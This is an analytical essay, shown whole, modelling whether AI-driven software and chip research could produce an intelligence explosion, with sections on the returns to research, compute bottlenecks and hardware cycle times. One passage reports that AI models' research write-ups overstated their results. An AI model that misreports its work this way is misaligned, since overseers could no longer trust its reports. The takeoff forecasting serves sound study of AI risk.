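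None of this is about AI chips directly, but their price seems to have fallen at a similar pace. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses an estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance from graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, has fallen by 30 percent a year. That means computation per dollar has grown by about 36 percent a year, compared with 35 percent for transistors on the same scale, so the numerator of r looks about right.

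The growth rate of research effort, the denominator in this estimate, is the problem. The data from Bloom and colleagues stop in 2014, before the boom in AI chips, and Nintil objects that the analysis leaves out Nvidia's graphics processors. The AI chip industry has expanded so quickly that its research effort seems likely to have grown much faster than 6.8 percent a year. If the rate was 10 percent, r is 3.6, and if it was 20 percent, r is 1.8. Some of the recent research hasn't produced results yet, though, so dividing recent growth rates may understate the return.

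Research outside the semiconductor industry further complicates the estimate. Bloom and colleagues mention that a discovery in another branch of materials science might improve chips. In their data, it would raise the measured productivity of semiconductor research, even though no semiconductor company paid for it. If AI speeds up chip research but not the surrounding sciences, the industry will have fewer outside discoveries per unit of its own effort than in the past, and r will be lower than the historical record suggests. The record could also understate r, because companies may spend part of their budgets on defending their market position, and AI research aimed only at better chips could achieve more per dollar than past spending did on average.

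Chips are also an unusually favorable case. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. For broad samples of public companies, β is between 0.9 and 1.8, which corresponds to an r between roughly 0.6 and 1.1. Returns to chip research may have been so high because shrinking transistors provided the same kind of improvement for decades. If further gains require a series of unrelated ideas, returns could fall toward those of ordinary companies, and an r of 1 would then be a reasonable guess instead of an extreme one.

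An r of 2.5 to 3.5 seems a safer starting point for AI chips than 5. Partial automation could still be enough at those values, but 14 to 20 percent of chip research would have to be automated once software's r had fallen to 0.5, and twice that if software had stopped improving.

### How long the acceleration takes

Dramatic growth may still be decades away when feedback crosses the threshold. If a single fully automated technology initially grows by 20 percent a year, with no loss from parallel work, the standard model reaches infinity in 10 years with an r of 2 and in 55 years with an r of 1.1. In their column, Davidson and colleagues accept that output may take many decades to explode when feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

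For chips, the decades of research already done add to the wait, because chips become 32 times as good each time cumulative research doubles. At the historical pace, that takes about ten years. Suppose AI labor suddenly increases about a thousandfold, as in the earlier example, while human research effort keeps growing by 6.8 percent a year. The table gives the time until chips are 32 times as good.

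| Share of chip research AI performs | No loss from parallel work (λ = 1) | Large loss (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 3.3 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 5 months | just under 3 years |

A λ of 0.4 means that 32 times as much research speeds up progress only 4 times. The value comes from *GATE* (2025), which documents the automation model described earlier. *GATE* takes it from research on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data, so it is a weak guide to semiconductors. *GATE* then multiplies it by 0.35, because research labor grows less than proportionally with research spending, and gets 0.14 for hardware. AI labor would avoid much of this spending problem, since companies could copy AI workers instead of competing for a limited number of specialists, so 0.4 is the more relevant figure here.

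With 10 percent automation, even a thousandfold increase in AI labor shortens ten years of chip progress to six or eight. The growth rate may keep rising after that, but this speedup is far from what most people mean by an intelligence explosion. Much faster progress requires AI to do a large share of chip research. At 50 percent, the share matters more than whether r is 5 or 3, because the remaining human work limits overall progress much less.

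These times cover only research. The model has no delay between designing a chip and manufacturing it, so a better chip immediately provides more AI labor. Ord argues that growth can't reach a singularity unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero, which is hard to imagine for a loop that includes manufacturing.

The model's investment assumptions are also optimistic, and the paper calls the investment rates in its simulations unrealistic. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the column. Part of that growth comes from better chips, but much of it comes from companies spending a growing share of their money on computing, which can't continue for long. If computing took 1 percent of the economy's output and that share doubled every year, it would exceed all output within seven years. Once the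 share stopped rising, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. The condition for an explosion doesn't depend on a rising share, because extra output can pay for extra chips, but an early explosion might.

The model also treats each r as constant and places no ceiling on chips or software. Cunningham and colleagues allow the strength of feedback to change as AI improves. They point out that progress can then accelerate by itself temporarily, which they still consider important. In the case where software has slowed and AI does 10 percent of chip research, every thousandfold increase in AI labor requires about 1.5 orders of magnitude of improvement from chips and the same from software. If software had only 3 orders of magnitude left, AI labor could grow a thousandfold about twice before further growth had to come from chips alone. For the feedback loop to continue, AI would by then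 have to be doing at least 20 percent of chip research.

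## The view that software gets most of the way before it slows

Hardware feedback might come too late to matter much. If AI becomes far more capable than humans within a year or two by improving its own software, better chips would only determine how much further it goes. People who hold this view accept that software progress will eventually slow, but they expect a great deal of progress before then.

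The argument for this view starts from the claim that a company could run millions of AI researchers on the chips it already has, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, and they guess that this workforce would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

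The pace of later doublings depends on r. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is still five doublings in 300 days, a 32-fold improvement, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to a year of recent AI progress from chips and software combined. So once AI matches top researchers, the software loop could add about a year's worth of progress even if it slows from the start.

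### How far software might go

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates this. The simulation starts when each human researcher can be replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed and draw the other values at random from wide ranges.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
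|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limit | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
| Increase in pace from doubling the researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

Davidson and Houlden find about a 60 percent chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses at least ten. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40 and 10 percent, respectively. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including gains from better and more numerous chips, and corresponds to roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Three years is therefore about three orders of magnitude, and they note that getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years.

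To show what larger gains might mean, they cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six OOMs might let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level systems would then have 30 million superhuman ones.

In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Running its formula with the middle value of every assumption gives this path:

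| Time since full automation | Software gain so far | r | Pace relative to recent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.2 | 4 times |
| 5 months | 2 OOMs | 1.0 | 5 times |
| 12 months | 4 OOMs | 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| 20 months | 5.5 OOMs | 0.6 | the same |

Progress speeds up by only about 30 percent over five months and then slows. Most of the gain comes from the initial jump, when software progress becomes eight times as fast and AI progress as a whole four times as fast. The size of that jump is uncertain. Five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast when asked directly, and gave higher figures when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value below most of the researchers' estimates, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

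On this path, software gets only halfway to its limit before AI progress returns to its old pace. By then, AI has made as much progress since matching human researchers as would have taken five or six years at the old pace. This supports the software-first view well. But r is still 0.6, so even modest hardware feedback could restore acceleration, and extremely capable AI would be available to contribute to that feedback.

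Chan and colleagues describe a faster acceleration, without assuming an initial jump. They use estimates of r from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that if r stayed that high, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Their calculation uses an average λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because researchers get in each other's way. With the same r and Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead, and software has to improve by 6 OOMs along the way. It seems unlikely that r would stay constant over such a long stretch. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval for r also includes values below 1.

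### How close AI is to doing the research

Both calculations start from full automation, which AI companies have not yet reached. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that trend to tentatively suggest that AI could handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

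Writing code is only part of research, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI describe a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. The human method, which the AI models had not seen, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. An automated research program that relied on its own inflated findings would waste experiments following them up.

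This is only one test against one method, so it can't show how often AI would find something useful across thousands of attempts. But other results suggest the same conclusion. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work to see whether they could replace its staff, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet".

Google DeepMind's account of its own work is harder to interpret. In October 2026, the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of AI capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Then in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that progress in recursive self-improvement had helped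 make recent Gemini models more capable and speed up their release, as 羅 (2026) reports in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*.

Both statements can be true. If research problems get harder as quickly as AI makes researchers more productive, AI's contribution grows while the pace stays the same. That would also fit Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback is strengthening but can't yet sustain acceleration by itself. The steady index matters more for judging the software-first view, because that view requires the pace to rise.

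### Running short of ideas or of experiments

Even with full automation, software progress could stall for either of two reasons. Researchers might run short of ideas, so their experiments turn up less and less, which Davidson and Houlden model as r falling toward zero. Or researchers might have plenty of ideas but too little computing power to test them, since millions of AI researchers sharing today's chips would each get very little.

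The elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power determines how serious the shortage of experiments would be. If it is high, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing each one more carefully. Suppose thinking and computing initially matter equally, and AI then supplies a thousand times as much thinking. The table shows how much total research effort increases, first with the same number of chips for experiments and then with ten times as many.

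| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with the same chips | Effort with ten times the chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 20 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | about 330 times | about 350 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. The highest and lowest values in the table are close to the rival estimates in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. For each 1 percent fall in this relative price, the companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that computing substituted for people quite easily.

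Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that research depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that people couldn't replace them. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

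With an elasticity above 1, a software explosion requires the usual condition that r exceed 1. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion on fixed chips would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So the two estimates lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether software can get far by itself.

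Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations and don't know how much computing each company used for research. They assume it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption matters most for the estimate near zero, because it implies the number of large experiments each company could run never changed.

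The estimate near zero is also difficult to reconcile with the history of software progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation required to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. If the number of large experiments really stayed constant and additional researchers couldn't make up for it, progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Either researchers can replace some experiments, or something else kept software progress going. (Growing scale is a good candidate.)

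Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computation needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them. This doesn't help if useful experiments have to keep up with the leading models, because better software reduces the computation needed to train those models by the same factor. A more promising route is to learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments can prevent a stall only if AI keeps getting better at it.

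In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 percent. This suggests that today's researchers could manage with less computing power, but it is weak evidence about a laboratory with 900 times as much thinking for every chip. The elasticity of substitution between people and chips could easily be high near today's mix and low when the mix becomes that lopsided.

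### How new chips could revive software progress

If software progress stalls because ideas are running out, more chips add computation but do little to improve software. If it stalls because researchers can't run enough experiments, more chips add computation and also help researchers improve software. For example, if software efficiency doubles each time the number of experiments doubles, ten times as many chips would eventually increase effective compute by two orders of magnitude, one from the chips themselves and one from the software they help researchers find.

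This works only if companies use enough of the new chips for experiments. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models, and companies use the new chips to train even larger models, they end up with the same number of experiments as before. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to use the chips for larger models.

Larger training runs could still revive software progress if some algorithms work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and his coauthors, suggests that this effect has been important. According to an estimate drawn from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and his coauthors tested individual innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.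 They attribute most of the difference to scale.

They reconstruct a gain of about 3,400 times for 2023. In logarithmic terms, 88 percent of it comes from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may have been a few discoveries whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

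The evidence for this is not conclusive. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, so the figures for 2023 are very long extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for improvements that grow with scale and found their effect negligible, though it tested this less directly, by fitting curves to results from many different models. Progress at a fixed level of ability has also continued. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

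The disagreement has a large effect on r. Davidson and Houlden start with an r of 1.4 from image recognition, the area with the best data, and raise it to 4 to include more capable models and improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer explore ever larger scales, where discoveries may be easy. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for easier gains running out by 2030.

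| Assumption about scale | r by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fixed chips, small-scale gains as low as Gundlach and colleagues find | just under 1 |
| Fixed chips, Davidson and Houlden's allowance for scale | 1.2 |
| Fixed chips, no allowance for scale (as the GPT-2 figure suggests) | 2.1 |
| Chips grow as they have in the past | 2.8 |

The other rows repeat Davidson and Houlden's steps with one or both of the hardware allowances changed. The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic, because a software explosion would run on today's enormous data centers, where innovations that depend on scale already work well. The highest figure includes some gains that come from the chips rather than from research. Still, the gap between 1.2 and 2.8 suggests that a growing stock of chips could more than double the returns to software research.

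So a shortage of experiments makes an early stall more likely, which weakens the software-first view. It also strengthens the case for hardware feedback, because the stalled software still has a lot to gain from new chips, including those that companies would have bought anyway. Forethought's simulation leaves those chips out, even though AI companies' computing capacity has recently been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would add another tenfold increase in 20 months.

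### Three courses, and who would control them

How far software progress gets before it slows also affects how quickly hardware feedback could begin. Forethought considers three courses plausible, which differ mainly in how capable AI is by the time software progress slows.

| Course | What software does by itself | How hardware feedback begins |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Never drives accelerating progress | At about the pace of progress in 2020–2024, then faster and faster |
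| Bumpy | Advances rapidly, then slows after about 3 OOMs | Somewhat slowly, after a lull |
| Rapid | Advances by 6 OOMs or more within months | Very quickly, before anyone notices a slowdown |

On the rapid course, AI is so capable by the time software progress levels off that it can greatly shorten the delays in making chips. It would start with the improvements that take effect soonest, such as chip designs that existing factories can make without new equipment, and then find faster ways to build factories. On the bumpy course, AI is better than any human researcher but still has to work largely within the industry's existing schedules.

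Ability matters so much here because, in the previous section's growth model, the speed of chip research depends heavily on the share of it that AI can do. Only more capable AI can raise that share, not more copies of the same AI. If the extra 3 OOMs on the rapid course let AI take over most of the remaining research tasks, they could speed up chip research far more than we would expect from the number of AI workers alone.

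But being better at AI research may not make AI much better at chipmaking. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a strong software loop could improve narrow abilities, such as optimizing AI software, without improving broad ones much. AI can quickly test a change to a training program, but learning to fix a faulty manufacturing process requires factory data, which AI companies mostly don't have. Hardware progress could therefore still start slowly after a software explosion of 6 OOMs, at least until AI had learned chipmaking.

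With the middle values in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software gains 4 orders of magnitude in the first year and 5.5 by the time AI progress returns to its old pace. This result falls between the bumpy and rapid courses, and small changes in their assumptions would move it toward either one. Current evidence on automated research favors the gradual course more than their simulation does, because each year it takes to reach full automation gives chip companies another year to expand and to automate their own work.

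Each course would put different people in control. On the rapid course, power would go to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Forethought expects this to be the United States and possibly a single company, which could pull far ahead before anyone else could respond. On the bumpy course, the same company or country would have an early lead, but it would depend on chipmakers and their governments for further progress, and the lull would give rivals time to catch up. On the gradual course, AI companies, the chip industry, and the countries able to build factories and power stations fastest would share power.

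## The view that the hardware loop turns too slowly for an explosion

A better chip can't help design its successor until it has been made and installed in a data center. The growth model behind the 20 percent threshold leaves out this delay, but Ord's analysis centers on it. He uses "generation time" to mean the time a feedback loop takes to get from one improved AI to the next. It ranges from seconds, when AI rewrites the prompts and tools around a model, to decades, when the loop requires a new kind of chip-printing machine.

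This is a problem for the view that hardware will continue an explosion that software began. An explosion requires the generation time to shrink, but it gets much longer when software returns diminish and progress comes to depend on chips.

### Cycles that keep getting shorter

In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, where AI researchers run on the chips they improve, infinitely many doublings of chip speed fit into four years:

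2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each cycle adds one doubling, so all of the acceleration comes from the cycles getting shorter. If every cycle took two years, ten doublings would take 20 years instead of just under four. To keep to the faster schedule, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install the tenth generation of chips in a day and a half, and the twentieth in two minutes.

The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), starts when machines can match human computer scientists. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years if humans do all the research, and proportionally faster as AI enlarges the research community. If a year's spending would initially buy AI equal to a tenth of the human community, growth reaches infinity after about 11 years. Ten times the spending cuts this to less than five years. The equations leave out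 construction time, so each dollar immediately buys working AI researchers, who immediately speed up progress. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations stop being valid as that date approaches, but he still considered a hundredfold increase within the 11 years very likely.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec models computers that produce new knowledge at a rate that rises with their total power. If only the speed of each computer or only the number of computers grows in proportion to knowledge, total power does too, and growth is exponential. If both grow in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and the model produces an explosion in which knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

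Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that this happens when the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to knowledge raised to any power above 1, although a power of 1.01 puts the date a hundred times as far away as a power of 2. The equations also include no delay.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is more explicit about the physical requirements. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagines researchers who run as software on their own chips, whose speed doubles in 18 months and then again in nine. He calls this unrealistic and uses it only to illustrate strong feedback. The feedback works only if the researchers' sensors, robots and factories speed up along with their thinking. If they do, even a long stall hardly matters, because researchers who run 64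 times as fast would get through ten years of fruitless work in about two months. But if the stall comes from construction that still moves at its old pace, they have to wait the full ten years.

### When growth can reach infinity

Ord replaces continuous feedback with separate cycles. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the amount that cycle adds to AI's capability. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

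T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

For the total gain to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many cycles have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up without bound. If cycles have a minimum length, only a finite number can finish by a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too.

The cycles also have to shrink quickly enough. Suppose the nth generation of chips is n times as fast as the first, and cycles shorten accordingly. They take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and these times add up without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles take two years, six months, less than three months and so on, and they all fit into 3.3 years. (Even the slower schedule completes a million cycles within 29 years, so the difference between finite and infinite can matter less than it sounds.)

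Even enormous gains per generation can't compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly. Suppose a new generation of chips always takes two years. The table compares a gain that stays at four times per generation with one that grows from four times to eight, 16, 32 and 64 as better chips run more AI researchers.

| Years | Chip quality, constant gain | Chip quality, growing gain | Doubling time with growing gain |
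|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 months |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 8 months |
| 6 | 64 | 512 | 6 months |
| 8 | 256 | about 16,000 | 4.8 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 million | 4 months |

With the constant gain per generation, growth is exponential, with one doubling a year. With the growing gain, progress accelerates and the doubling time falls toward zero, but chips never become infinitely good because even a century allows only 50 generations.

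Ord warns against confusing doubling time with generation time. Doubling time is generation time divided by the number of doublings in each cycle, so it can fall because cycles get shorter or because each cycle produces more doublings. If AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, progress would be accelerating but not necessarily heading for infinity.

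### How much time a delay costs

Adding a delay to the standard growth model makes it easier to see how much a slow hardware cycle holds back growth. In the earlier case, a fully automated technology initially improves by 20 percent a year and, with an r of 2, reaches infinity in ten years. With the delay, AI has to research each generation of chips using the previous generation until the cycle ends.

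| Chip improvement | No delay | One-year cycle | Two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 9.7 years | 13 years | 16 years |
| 1 million times | just under 10 years | 15 years | 18 years |
| Infinite | 10 years | never | never |

A two-year cycle delays the millionfold improvement by eight years, but progress still accelerates throughout. A long generation time alone therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that hardware can sustain this acceleration.

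The last cycle is hard to believe, though, because chips become about 350 times as good in a single generation, between years 16 and 18. Engineers learn some of what they need for the next generation by making and testing the current one, which presumably limits how much a single new design can improve. If AI can improve chips by at most, say, a factor of four per generation, then a fixed two-year cycle does stop the acceleration, and growth settles at one doubling a year. So the strength of the delay argument depends on how much chips can improve in one cycle as well as how long the cycle lasts.

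Chip companies could start a new design every month without waiting to finish the last one, and better chips would then arrive every month. But each design would still take time to become a chip, so the AI that worked on it would have run on chips from before that delay. Ord considers continuous growth with a fixed delay of this kind and finds that it can accelerate but can't reach infinity.

### Faster cycles, then a steady pace

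Ord expects AI to shorten its cycles considerably before they reach some minimum. He finds it plausible that each cycle would then add the same proportional gain, which gives a sequence of phases. The example in the table starts with a fourfold gain every two years and has a minimum cycle length of six months.

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | Steady exponential growth | Four times better every two years |
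| Speeding up | AI shortens each cycle | Cycles of two years, then one year |
| Fast and steady | Cycles stop getting shorter | Four times better every six months |
| Leveling off | Chips approach their limits | Each cycle adds less |

If every cycle takes two years, chips become a million times as good after 20 years. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the last until cycles reach their minimum length, the same improvement takes seven years. If each cycle is only 10 percent shorter than the last, it takes 13 years. So even when AI can eventually make cycles very short, how quickly it shortens them can make a difference of several years.

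The steady phase depends on an assumption that the theorem does not supply, that each cycle adds the same proportional gain, and Ord notes that other patterns are possible. If r stayed above 1 and AI could turn its extra research into larger gains per cycle, progress would keep accelerating after the cycles stopped getting shorter. It would slow only when r fell or chips neared a physical limit.

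### Whether AI can shorten the cycle

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a hardware cycle. Suppose a two-year cycle is half design and half manufacturing, and each generation of chips doubles the speed of the AI designers. Successive cycles take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, and no cycle can take less than 12 unless AI speeds up manufacturing too.

Forethought argues that the slowest step wouldn't have to set the pace, because AI could start with chip designs that existing factories can make and use the resulting progress to shorten the slower steps. Forethought also thinks that basic materials science, which can take even longer to produce results, contributes relatively little to better chips.

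But Forethought counts ASML's research among the larger sources of progress, and that research is slow to take effect. The quick gains may also run out. Ord points out that AI can keep rewriting the prompts and tools around a fixed model, but it will probably soon run out of improvements that don't require a better model. Chip designers could similarly run out of improvements if they have to keep using the same manufacturing equipment.

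Estimates of rapid industrial growth suggest how short the physical delays could become. Damon Binder (2026), a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if robots and AI did all the labor, factories and machines could reproduce themselves fast enough to double the economy's output roughly every year. His more detailed series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, finds a doubling time of about 13 months even when new structures take six months to build and equipment takes about five weeks.

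In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly, with thin panels that need to last only a year. He estimates that the system and the factories that make it could double in between ten days and a month, with delays of up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain included.

Delays matter more as everything else gets faster. If the factories aren't counted, Binder's leanest design takes 1.7 days to generate the energy used to make it, and an average production lag of 1.8 days cuts its maximum growth rate almost in half. A design with overnight storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and a lag of 2.4 days cuts its growth rate by only a sixth. A month's delay would barely slow an industry that doubles every few years, but it would substantially slow one that could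 otherwise double every few weeks.

These figures make it harder to argue that physical production inevitably takes years, but they are much weaker evidence about chips. Binder acknowledges that chips and robots could be tighter constraints than energy because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He also allows for decades of engineering advances. AI might compress those decades, but the existing chip industry would still have to carry out AI's first improvements to chip factories.

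### Doubling as fast as fruit flies

Forethought goes further and suggests that effective compute could conceivably double in about a day. A thousandfold increase would then take about ten days, compared with three years at the recent pace. Forethought intends this as a theoretical limit and stresses that regulation or physical constraints could keep progress from ever getting near it.

For software, they note that developers can test some improvements to an already trained model within a day. Once those run out, the time needed to train a new model limits the pace of progress. For chip production, they point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Each new fly has a brain, so the population's total computing capacity can double that quickly too. They find it hard to say whether chip technology could double as fast, but see no obvious reason why it couldn't if factories could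 make chips in a day.

Fruit fly populations double quickly partly because a female can lay hundreds of eggs. A fly takes about ten days to develop from egg to adult. If a population grows a hundredfold in two weeks, it doubles about every two days, even though its generation time is two weeks. By Ord's condition, this kind of growth can't reach infinity, but it can still be fast.

Flies also copy their brains without improving them. Their reproduction is therefore at most evidence about AI making more chips of an existing design, not about how quickly it could invent a better chip, learn to manufacture it and use it to invent the next one.

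The comparison is loose even for production. Flies grow on food that other organisms have already made, while chip factories need highly purified materials and elaborate machines. Forethought adds that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run many types of software, and that such flexible computing power might take longer to make. Binder objects similarly to using algae as a model. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

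Evolution did not select for copying computing power as fast as possible, however, and Forethought thinks machines designed for that purpose could well do it faster than organisms reproduce. In a comment on the essay *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader proposes breeding fly-sized organisms, whose total mass could double every one to three days, and then merging them into large biological robots through metamorphosis. But metamorphosis reshapes a single animal, and nothing in nature suggests that it could combine millions of them into a working machine. Larger animals also tend to reproduce more slowly.

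The fruit-fly argument shows that physics allows the amount of computing matter to double within days, but it is weak evidence that the chip industry could approach that speed soon after AI automates it. A production system that worked like living things would have little in common with today's chip factories, so AI would first have to develop it while running on chips from those factories.

### What a delay rules out

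If each generation of software or hardware takes at least some fixed time, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time. This undermines the end dates from models without delays, including the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years. If each new generation of chips took two years, AI would get only three generations in that time.

But a growth model can be useful even if it predicts an impossible infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares growth models to theories of gravity, which also produce infinities where they stop applying. He thinks we should judge growth models more by how well they fit past and present growth. A model that correctly predicted a millionfold improvement in chips would be valuable even if it also predicted an infinite one.

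Very fast but finite growth could also matter about as much as an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, we would get a decade of human-paced progress every year, with many of the same dangers, even if the pace never rose again. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, but he worries that a sudden jump of five years' progress in one year could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise prompt regulation or safety improvements.

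Even a constant tenfold speed-up in hardware progress requires shorter cycles. If chips are to become 32 times as good every year instead of every decade, each generation would have to be about 1,000 times as good as the last with a two-year cycle, about six times as good with a six-month cycle, and only a third better with a one-month cycle. The delay argument is therefore strong against a hardware explosion that begins while new chips still take years, but much weaker once AI has cut the cycle to months.

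Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. If hardware is to sustain the explosion after software progress slows, similar figures from chipmakers and their equipment suppliers would be at least as useful. A steady fall in the time from a new chip design to working chips in data centers would be an early sign that the hardware loop was speeding up.

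## The view that human tasks, experiments and capital set the pace

Shorter cycles would add little to chip progress if AI could speed up only some of the work in each cycle. Many economists think that research and production consist of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so output depends mostly on the slowest task, known as a weak link. Even a vast amount of AI labor would then achieve little while people or physical equipment still did some of the work.

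Suppose a chip company's engineers propose 100 changes to its manufacturing process each week, and its pilot line can test all 100 by running test wafers (thin discs of silicon) through the line and measuring the results. If AI raises the number of proposals to a million a week, the line can still test only 100. AI can choose the most promising 100, learn more from each result, and replace some tests with simulations. All of that helps, but each further improvement in the proposals helps less while the number of tests stays the same.

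How quickly the benefit runs out depends on the elasticity of substitution. With Davidson and colleagues' split of 60 percent thinking and 40 percent equipment, an elasticity of 0.5 means that, relative to today,

research input = 1 / (0.6/thinking + 0.4/equipment)

With today's equipment, six times as much thinking doubles research input, and a million times as much multiplies it by 2.5, which is the limit however much thinking is added. With an elasticity of 1, which their estimate for chips uses, a million times as much thinking would multiply research input by about 4,000.

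### How bottlenecks limit research

A company that saves money on engineers could spend it on more equipment. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where a laboratory can move a fixed budget to whatever is limiting its research. In the chip example, free AI engineers would let the company buy 2.5 times as much equipment, and research could then go 6.25 times as fast.

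Jones's examples also use an elasticity of 0.5. About a third of research spending overall goes to equipment, materials and buildings. Jones asks what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at various tasks.

| Where machines become infinitely productive | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what equipment and materials do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything equipment and materials do now | 2.25 times |
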